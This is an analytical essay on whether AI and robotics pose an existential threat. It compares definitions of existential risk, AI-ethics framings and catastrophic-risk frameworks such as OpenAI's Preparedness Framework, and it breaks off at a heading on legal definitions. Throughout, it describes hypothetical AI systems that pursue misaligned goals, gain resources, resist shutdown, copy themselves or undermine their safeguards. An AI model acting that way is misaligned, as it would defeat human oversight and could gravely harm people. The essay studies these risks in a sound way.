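# Whether AI and Robotics Are an Existential Threat, and How AI Ethics Frames the Claim

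## What has to be judged: the claim and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or robots that run on them, will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Many of the researchers who built the field take this possibility seriously. Others who study AI see serious but familiar problems (biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance, unreliable weapons) that societies can contest and correct. People on both sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined before anyone's evidence can carry much weight.

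### The machines

Artificial intelligence is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face, planning a route or writing a program. A robot is a physical machine with sensors that take in information about its surroundings and actuators, such as grippers or wheels, that exert force on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats the two as overlapping sets. A self-driving car is both, a chatbot is only AI, and a typical factory arm is a robot with almost no AI, since it follows a fixed script in a tightly controlled space and doesn't learn. Humanoid robots, the kind usually shown in films, make up a very small share of all robots.

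An AI agent is a system that acts on its own over many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, contrast a system that answers a question and stops with one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at each stage. They also distinguish ability from access. A program may be excellent at mathematics but have little influence outside the room where people use it, while a much weaker program connected to a critical decision can do real damage.

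General AI (often "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) means AI that performs at roughly human level across most intellectual tasks, rather than on one kind of problem. Nobody has defined that level exactly. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including science, planning and dealing with people. Neither term implies that the machine is conscious or malicious, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe would not require consciousness or malice.

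### What makes a harm existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person), producing a grid of six cells with an example in each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
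| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

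Bostrom puts a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich in the endurable column because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Genocide also falls outside the existential cell, although it is total for the people who suffer it. The grid sorts harms by how much of humanity's future they destroy, not by how urgently anyone should act.

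Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added time to the grid. Scope now ranged from one person to "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations), and severity ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk had to be both pan-generational and crushing. A worldwide tyranny that soon collapses would be crushing but not pan-generational, so it would not qualify.

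He also listed four ways humanity could lose its future. It could die out early. It could survive but never reach "technological maturity", his term for nearly the greatest feasible control over nature. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and ruin things afterwards. The second way includes a humanity that lives comfortably at a fixed level of technology for as long as the Earth lasts, which many people would not call a catastrophe.

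Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a shorter definition: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents that humans might create. Everyone's definition covers extinction, but philosophers still argue over the rest. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, for example.

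The most workable definition of existential threat for judging claims about AI is probably the one in Sienicki and Sienicki, who distinguish three endpoints and require separate evidence for each. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people, even if numerous and well fed, have lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it. A process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everybody, because people live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. A collapse could last a century without being permanent. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can still take them back.

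To explain why the line is drawn at permanence rather than at some number of deaths, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the larger difference is between the first and the second. Parfit thought it was between the second and the third, because only the third removes all the history that could have followed.

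Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or a hundred million. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when a life is lived. Someone can reject both assumptions and still use the definition. The large numbers explain why some writers spend their careers on probabilities that others would ignore, but they do not make extinction more likely.

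Two other classes of harm fall below the existential level. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of grave harm across the world that humanity could still survive and recover from. It has no single threshold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. The first test counts people affected rather than deaths, so mass unemployment could meet it without killing anyone. Laws and company safety policies set their own thresholds, usually far below extinction.

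A societal challenge is a harm, however serious, that institutions can contest, absorb and reverse for society as a whole. They cannot always undo it for the victims, as when someone dies in a car crash. If a hiring program turns down qualified women, they can sue, a regulator can fine the employer and a legislature can ban the practice. Grey and Segerie point to a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, from car crashes to leaks of personal data.

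### Three kinds of cause

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system or robot. The machine may work exactly as its makers intended.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. Neither wishes anyone harm, but the system turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve the problem, killing the person who asked.

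Slow structural change is harder to see because no one is to blame and nothing has malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had sorted AI dangers into misuse and accidents, and that some dangers fit neither, such as the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence. Suppose better AI let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if every machine worked and no one wanted a war. Structural change also includes a gradual concentration of power, or a growing dependence on automated systems for decisions that people forget how to make themselves. Some writers call such gradual risks "accumulative", in contrast to "decisive" risks, which arrive in a single event.

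The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, divides the risks in a similar way. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists its three classes as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunction" is broader than misalignment, since it also covers a broken sensor. Real cases also mix the causes, and Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Limits on who may use a system can hinder a terrorist but do nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal, and neither these limits nor better engineering would ease tension between two nuclear powers.

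### Where the idea came from

The fear is older than the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and that only the timing was in question. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance rather than metal. The workers rise up and deliberately kill every human being but one, winning through numbers and physical force.

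Alan Turing saw the danger in machines' minds rather than their bodies. In a 1951 talk, he supposed that thinking machines were possible, noted that they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits, and concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". He gave little detail of how this would happen. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later debate is about that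 condition.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, in what he judged to be rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that the world is a computer simulation that someone switches off. He made the full case for that fourth danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and within a year or so Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were voicing the same concern in public.

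### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders at Meta had not signed.

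The sentence was kept short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it, but this made it less precise. It gives no date, probability or cause. The word "other" makes extinction one of a class of "societal-scale risks". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the phrase in the same broad sense, which includes extinction. But most pandemics and many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, and in ordinary English "societal" suggests something smaller still.

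The material around the statement made the claim even less clear. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which is more than the signatories had agreed to, because two dangers can both deserve priority without being the same size. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, but permanent disempowerment is one of the three existential endpoints in Sienicki and Sienicki. A week later, the center's newsletter listed extinction alongside misinformation, arbitrary bias, cyberattacks and weaponization.

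The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, openly described a broad spectrum of risks and presented the sentence as a way to discuss the most severe, so none of this was deceptive. Still, a hurried reader could conclude that fake videos threaten the species, or that extinction is just another social-policy issue.

### Five questions for a loose sentence

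Anyone who wants to test a claim of this kind, or make one worth testing, has to answer five questions.

1. Which outcome? Extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment, or something humanity would recover from?
2. By what cause? Misuse, misalignment, slow structural change, or a stated mixture?
3. By when?
4. How likely?
5. How much does AI add to a danger that exists without it?

The third question, about the time span, matters. A 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2035 and a 5 per cent chance at any time in the next thousand years are very different forecasts, and they call for different policies. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and hold that a probability without a time span is uninformative.

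On the fourth question, "risk" is a weaker term than people expect. For Bostrom, a risk exists wherever the best current knowledge leaves some chance of the outcome. He counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. By that standard, it is almost impossible to deny that AI is an existential risk, since a denial would require near-certainty about machines that do not exist yet. In everyday talk, people who call something an "existential threat" usually mean that the outcome is fairly likely or already on its way, which is a much stronger claim. Much of the public dispute is between people who deny the strong claim and people who are defending the weak one.

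It also matters which event the probability belongs to. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total in two. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E for any of the three existential endpoints, and Q for the chance that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were 10 per cent and humanity had a 95 per cent chance of coming through one, the first term would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. Quoting the 10 per cent as the risk of extinction would overstate that risk by a factor of at least twenty. The second term covers the slow route, in which people lose control of their future without a catastrophe along the way, and leaving it out means assuming that this cannot happen.

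The fifth question is the one loose claims most often leave unanswered. People could make biological weapons before there were chatbots, and nuclear war doesn't require AI, so the risk attributable to AI is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. That difference can be negative for some dangers. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might reduce the risk from other technologies, including engineered organisms.

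The sentence "AI is an existential threat" can express nine different claims, one for each combination of three existential endpoints and three causes, even before anyone adds a date or a probability. People also use it for things that are not existential in the strict sense.

| What the speaker may mean | What kind of claim it is | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 a superintelligence that nobody can stop will probably kill everyone | Extinction through misalignment | Whether such systems are coming, whether people can control them, how they would reach scattered survivors |
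| Within ten years terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen that kills a billion people | Global catastrophe through misuse | How much AI helps beyond what books and laboratories already offer, and how good the defences are |
| Over some generations people will hand their decisions to AI and lose every means of taking them back | Permanent disempowerment through structural change | Whether institutions keep a working power to reverse what they delegate |
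| Nobody can rule out that AI will one day end humanity | Existential risk in the weakest sense | Hardly anything could refute it |
| AI will wipe out illustration as a profession | Societal challenge | Figures on work and pay |

A person can consistently believe the second of these claims and reject the first, or fear the third and think the others are exaggerated. Each claim also needs its own evidence. A laboratory test in which a chatbot gives useful advice on growing a virus is evidence about the second claim, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence. The denial is ambiguous too. "AI is not an existential threat" may mean that extinction is impossible, that it is unlikely this century, or only that present systems could not cause it, and good grounds for the last are not grounds for the first.

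## Recognising how AI ethics writers frame the claim

AI ethicists study how people should design and use AI and robots, focusing mostly on present systems and justice. AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems, including at extreme scale. Human extinction is a familiar topic in AI safety but a marginal one in AI ethics, where writers may leave it until last or mention it mainly to dismiss it.

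A text's frame is the set of choices its author makes before arguing anything: which harm to describe, whom to hold responsible, how far ahead to look, what to count as evidence and what to recommend. A single word can reveal the frame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* opens by referring to "substantial ethical and socio-political challenges", and the word "challenges" suggests problems that people expect to overcome. Readers who miss the frame can easily mistake it for a finding. For example, if an article on AI ethics never mentions extinction, its author may think the danger is negligible, or may think the subject belongs to other writers.

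### One encyclopedia entry, written twice

The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI and robotics in 2020 and rewrote it in early 2026. The author, title and publisher stayed the same, so the differences between the two versions show fairly well how the treatment of existential risk has changed.

In 2020, Müller covered ten debates. Seven were about AI as a tool (privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and autonomous systems) and two were about machines as moral agents. The tenth was about the "Singularity", the point at which something like Good's intelligence explosion escapes human control, and it included existential risk as a subsection.

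This placement fits Müller's stated aim "to analyse the issues and to deflate the non-issues". He sorted old worries about technology into the quaint (trains are too fast for souls), the wrong (telephones will destroy personal communication), the true but minor (digital cameras will ruin film makers' business) and the true and important (cars will kill children and change the landscape). He also counted a problem as ethical only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. By that test, killing someone with AI is not an ethical problem, but whether such killing is ever permissible is. Extinction is hardly an ethical problem either, since people readily know that causing it would be wrong, but how much risk of extinction people may take and who gets to decide are ethical questions.

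The 2020 text also contrasts "small" problems with the "big ethics" of existential risk, but Müller attributes this contrast to two kinds of opponent and does not present it as his own ranking. One is the sceptic, such as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The other thinks information technology already distracts people from a loss of meaning in their lives. According to Müller, both would say that actual AI needs an ethics more than imagined AI does. Müller himself concluded that the singularity deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely, because its impact would be very high and the sceptics may be wrong.

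| | 2020 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Last of ten debates | Eighth of ten, before society and policy |
| Heading | "Singularity" | "Superintelligence & Existential Risk" |
| Dates that make no difference to the argument | 30, 300 or 3,000 years | 3, 30 or 3,000 years |
| Crimes committed with AI | Outside ethics unless their permissibility is in doubt | Still outside, but how AI makes them easier is a proper topic |
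| If the probability is very low | Discussion is justified | Discussion can be "justified and fruitful" |

The move from tenth place to eighth means less than it seems to, partly because it reflects a reorganisation. Müller had previously dealt with policy inside each debate, and in 2026 he gave it its own section at the end. Two other changes are more significant. The new heading names the harm itself instead of a theory of technological progress, and the shortest date fell from thirty years to three. The change to the rule about crimes also lets in a topic that the old rule had treated as marginal, since Müller's first example of what a chatbot might help someone do is build a virus.

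In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller describes two opposing trends. Avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at the major AI companies, so the subject is no longer on the fringe. Meanwhile, some of the discussion of long-term danger is "returning to general considerations of risk from AI". Positions on extinction seem to him to have hardened, and he sees more movement in the work on risk in general. He also cites the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who answer the usual charge that extinction claims are speculative by arguing that people who dismiss the prospect rely on "survival stories" that are just as speculative.

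His defence of discussing low-probability risks is sound, but it would cover almost any disaster that nobody can rule out, and it doesn't settle how much money or legislation a remote danger deserves. Müller notes that arguments about existential risk often come with what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a small chance of an enormous long-run gain outweighs a moderate and secure one. He thinks excessive caution has drawbacks, as excessive risk does.

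He also suggests that a writer's surroundings affect what looks important. Racial discrimination and economic injustice are more prominent in some societies, while superintelligence and perhaps environmental damage seem more central to people in affluent and peaceful ones. He gives no data for this impression. If he is right, it helps explain who worries about extinction, but the danger could still be real.

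### Five reasons for not framing ethics entirely as risk

The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives five reasons why AI ethics "should not be framed entirely in terms of 'risk'". Readers could mistake these for reasons to doubt existential risk, so each needs checking to see what it supports.

Müller's first reason is that some ethical considerations are not consequentialist, meaning that they do not depend on results. A company that secretly reads a patient's messages wrongs her even if nothing bad follows. The usual formula for risk, loss multiplied by probability, leaves that wrong out. But people can also speak of a risk to rights. In a review of writing on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) discuss a 2023 paper by Bajgar and Horenovsky that bases long-term AI safety on negative human rights (rights against interference), such as the rights to life and property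 and the right not to be tortured. This approach works for both a robotic cleaner and a future superintelligence. Müller's first reason therefore rules out a frame based only on expected losses, but not a broader notion of risk that includes rights.

The second reason is that ethicists have to discuss how to evaluate consequences. A forecast of deaths does not settle how to weigh people alive now against people who may never be born. This reason has the most force against existential claims, because the method of evaluation can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million expected lives, for example, depends on adding up all future lives. Still, some people who study risk already ask ethical questions. Müller cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wants every risk analysis to establish who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. In 2020 Müller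 complained that writers on existential risk usually ignored such work, a fault they could correct.

His third reason, that technical discussions about avoiding risks are not part of ethics, is the weakest of the five. Engineers make value judgements when they decide which failures to test for and how many to tolerate, and Müller himself wants AI ethics to give direction for "good engineering". His distinction fits academic philosophy better than it fits AI ethics, whose conferences also publish plenty of mathematics, much of it on how to measure fairness.

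Fourth, some negative consequences are already happening and so are not risks. If a faulty face-recognition match puts an innocent man in jail, he has been harmed, and calling that a risk makes it sound avoidable. This point is correct, and it is a good reason to distrust any survey of AI's dangers that discusses only future harms. But it cannot count against the existential claim, because human extinction is always in the future for anyone discussing it.

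The fifth reason is that AI ethics should not be framed only in negative terms and should offer a vision of "a future worth wanting". This is a good aim for Müller's field, but not every paper has to pursue it. Existential risk is also a less negative idea than it sounds. Bostrom and Ord define it by the loss of humanity's potential, which makes sense only if the future could be worth having. Their definitions leave open the harder question of whose idea of a good future counts.

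All five are reasons to do more than assess risk. None of them bears on whether AI could end humanity, and Müller does not say they do. He calls technical AI safety "a societally highly important task" and expects risk to come up in most ethical debates.

### Eighty-one papers on AI beyond human control

A single entry reflects one philosopher's judgement, so it helps to look at larger bodies of writing. Bareis and colleagues wanted to know which unstated assumptions make an AI catastrophe seem plausible in the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases, for papers that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search returned 233 results, or 188 after they removed duplicates. They checked the abstracts and kept 110 papers, each of which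 at least two of the three authors read. They then dropped 29 that did not fit, leaving 81.

They found bold claims with little support. Many papers presented humans and machines as rivals and treated victories at chess or Go as signs of a general ability. Many also tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without showing how a machine would acquire any of these. General AI "remains notoriously ill-defined", and some papers expressed an "almost messianic confidence" that it was coming. Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money, data centres, companies and governments that any such system would depend on.

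There were exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow the growth of machine intelligence. Leggett compared runaway AI with a market economy that already manipulates people for profit. Bareis and colleagues concluded that AI catastrophes are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Wishful worries are problems it would be nice to have instead of the present ones.

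That conclusion goes further than their method supports. They studied how authors argue, and a badly argued claim may still be true. They also give their results in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader can't tell whether twenty or sixty of the papers rely on machine sentience. The complaint about missing material conditions is fair, but not all of those conditions suggest that the risk is low. Thorstad relied on slowing hardware progress, whereas Müller reports in the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that computing power has grown even faster since about 2010 than the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted. Müller attributes this to falling prices and a sharp rise in investment.

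Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their two databases miss part of the field, and suspect that critics of the existential claim publish elsewhere. The databases also miss much of the other side, since AI safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts. The search would also have missed any technical paper on controlling AI systems that didn't use the search terms. The corpus is good evidence of how journal authors wrote about existential risk up to September 2024, but the search is now more than two years old and doesn't cover how the argument has developed since.

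Other critics examine the claim's language more than its assumptions. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, treat the growing influence of the existential argument as a form of AI hype and analyse it with ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Such work can help explain why the claim spread, but finding out whether it is true needs a different kind of inquiry, because people can hype a real danger.

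### What 3,550 abstracts contain

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI ethics with AI safety. For AI ethics, they took all 1,770 papers published since 2018 at the two main conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (833 papers) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (937). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 papers from other sources: 383 from an earlier review and 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and other organisations. They stopped collecting on 9 July 2025.

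After a first look with text-mining software, the two authors drew up 60 labels for the risks discussed in ethics papers and 56 for those in safety papers. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three labels. He or she did this twice, first with only the list for the paper's own field and then with both lists, to see where the fields overlap.

| Label | List | Times used |
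|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| No suitable way to measure fairness | Ethics | 319 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | Ethics | 161 |
| Lost jobs and polarised wages | Ethics | 15 |
| Poor choices in designing a model | Safety | 282 |
| Robots and other machines acting in the physical world | Safety | 154 |
| Wrongly specified goals and rewards | Safety | 145 |
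| Instrumental goals (means that serve almost any end, such as gaining resources) | Safety | 120 |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | Safety | 37 |
| Resistance to being shut down | Safety | 34 |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Safety | 21 |

The ethics papers are overwhelmingly about unfair treatment. Most of the safety papers deal with ordinary software failures, such as a model receiving data unlike anything in its training, so AI safety is not mainly about apocalypse, at least in this sample. This is partly because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the corpus by gathering papers from whole laboratories. Their safety papers include *Consistency Models*, a paper on generating images, which the annotator filed under malicious deepfakes.

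The study's most important gap for judging the existential claim is that none of its 116 labels is "human extinction". The labels name sources of danger and mostly omit outcomes, so an abstract about machines wiping out humanity would probably be counted under instrumental goals or self-improvement, alongside papers that predict nothing so drastic. The study therefore can't show what share of either field believes in, or even discusses, an existential threat. Technical authors and philosophers who write about the ethics of general AI, however, tend to agree that reducing existential risk is the central task.

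The fields also differ in method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer, and ethics researchers had not taken this up. Both fields want AI systems that people can understand, but ethics researchers want explanations that help hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want explanations that help prevent one.

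To see whether the fields are converging, they used a program that turns each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity. For two documents a and b this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen over the years. Safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper more than the other way round. By 2025 both fields were studying misleading benchmarks, weak governance and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules.

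This fits Müller's remark that some of the debate is returning to general risk, but it is weak evidence of agreement. The program will rate two papers on chatbots as similar even if their authors disagree on the important questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that researchers who write with AI tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. Their ethics corpus also leaves out philosophy journals and handbooks, where philosophers have written about extinction in detail.

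### An ethics chapter that takes extinction seriously

In "How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?", a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, Vold and Harris (2021) set out the argument for the claim in four premises, with conclusions drawn at three points. They did so because they thought the claim's defenders had rarely, if ever, written out its structure.

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, including their own.
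2. They may not be able to control such a system. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that humans cannot control.
3. How intelligent a system is does not determine what goals it has. An uncontrollable system could therefore have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that are harmful to humans. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

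Philosophers dispute several of these steps (Müller and Cannon think the last two rely on different notions of intelligence). The framing is modest, since the conclusion is only that such a system is possible, and nothing in the four steps makes it probable. Vold and Harris call the danger a "(very) low probability risk" that depends on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how far it could change the physical world. They give no calculation and say earlier in the chapter that they will not assign probabilities, so "very low" is best read as their impression. They formed that impression when each AI system could do only a narrow range of tasks, which is no longer the case.

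They separate direct from indirect existential risks. A direct one would kill everybody, as a gamma-ray burst might. An indirect one would remove what people need to survive, as a nuclear war might if it left too little habitable land. They put nearly all the dangers from AI in the indirect class. A system that covered the Earth in solar panels would destroy humanity's habitat as a side effect. Rival developers might skimp on safety in a race, and AI might unsettle nuclear deterrence. A terrorist might use AI at one point in a long chain of events. Their treatment of autonomous weapons is similar. The word "indirect" describes only how people would die and doesn't imply that fewer would, though it can sound reassuring.

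In their review of 81 papers, Bareis and colleagues object to authors who attribute human feelings and self-awareness to machines. Vold and Harris anticipate this objection and answer, as Sienicki and Sienicki do, that the danger requires neither consciousness nor malice. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. The objection does apply to the reviewed authors who make sentience the turning point, but not to this version of the argument.

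### How to classify a paper

A reader can usually identify the frame of a paper from the abstract, the introduction and the recommendations, by answering five questions.

1. What harm does the author name? Take the worst outcome that the author actually argues for, and ignore those mentioned in passing. Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are existential. Discrimination, lost work and surveillance are societal unless the author explains why nobody could ever reverse them.
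2. Whom or what does the author blame? It may be a company, a government, a criminal, the pressure of competition or the AI system itself.
3. How far ahead does the author look? Note any date, and note its absence.
4. What evidence does the author accept? Some want documented cases and measurements, and others will reason from premises about machines that do not exist yet.
5. What remedy does the author propose? Audits, lawsuits and a say for the people affected belong to a societal frame. Research on aligning or containing advanced systems usually belongs to an existential one.

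The chapter and the review make a good pair to practise on.

| Question | Vold and Harris | Bareis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mainly human extinction | Concentrated corporate power, dependence on private infrastructure, the policing of vulnerable groups |
| Blame | An AI system with the wrong goals; also racing developers and malicious users | Large technology companies, and people who promote stories of AI out of control |
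| Time | Future systems, with no date | "The here and now" |
| Evidence | Arguments from premises, illustrated with imagined cases | A close reading of papers; claims about the future must fit known economic, material and political limits |
| Remedy | Build systems whose values match human ones from the start | Calmer language, and attention to how AI is embedded in society |

Vold and Harris use an existential frame, and Bareis and colleagues use a societal one. A keyword search would misclassify the review by Bareis and colleagues, because "existential risk" appears throughout it. Place of publication would not reveal Vold and Harris's frame either, since their chapter comes from a handbook of ethics. Some papers mix the two frames. Bajgar and Horenovsky look to the long term, like most writers on existential risk, but the harm they name is the violation of ordinary human rights, and their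 remedy includes regulation. It is better to record such a paper as mixed than to assign it to one frame.

The fourth question deserves the most time, because an author's standard of evidence can determine the conclusion in advance. Human extinction has no precedent, so an author who accepts only documented cases will never find the claim supported, even if it is true. An author who asks only whether a catastrophe is possible will almost always find it supported. Before giving weight to either conclusion, a reader should ask what observation would have led that author to the opposite one.

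## Comparing this with the catastrophic-risk framing of AI safety

AI safety researchers, the leading AI companies and some legislators use a third framing, catastrophic risk, which specifies in advance what harm would count. They ask whether an AI system could cause harm above a stated size, such as the deaths of more than 50 people. Unlike existential risk, catastrophic risk usually depends only on the size of the harm, not on whether humanity could ever recover.

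In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues published an overview of "catastrophic" AI risks. They divided these into malicious use, a race between developers who skimp on safety, organisational failure (such as a laboratory accident) and rogue AI. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy that September, and OpenAI had written most of its own by December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

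Researchers still tend to group risks by cause. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to decide for themselves. The report has no separate classes for race and organisational failure, two of Hendrycks's four headings, probably because they explain why a company might release an unsafe system and are not harms in themselves. Grouping by cause puts voice-cloning fraud and an engineered pandemic in the same class, so anyone who wants to treat them differently also needs some measure of the size of the harm.

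### From a number of deaths to a test

Nobody can count the deaths a model will cause before it is released, so companies use two kinds of threshold. A harm threshold, set in deaths or money, defines which dangers are serious enough to track. A capability threshold is an ability that would make such a harm considerably more likely, and testers can look for it in a finished or unfinished model.

The biological part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a catastrophic harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The path it considers is someone with only basic technical training making a known pathogen. A model that could give such a person meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, crosses the "High" threshold, and OpenAI will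 not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole production process without a person. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

OpenAI gives a danger this full treatment only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
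2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe in the sense above.
4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable": either people feel it at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The net-new criterion isolates what AI adds to a danger. In April 2025, three areas met all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a second tier of "research categories" with lighter requirements. These abilities are among those that matter most to the argument about loss of control. They were placed in the second tier partly because the criteria require dangers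 to be measurable, and OpenAI could not yet test rigorously for some of the dangers in that tier.

### The legal definitions

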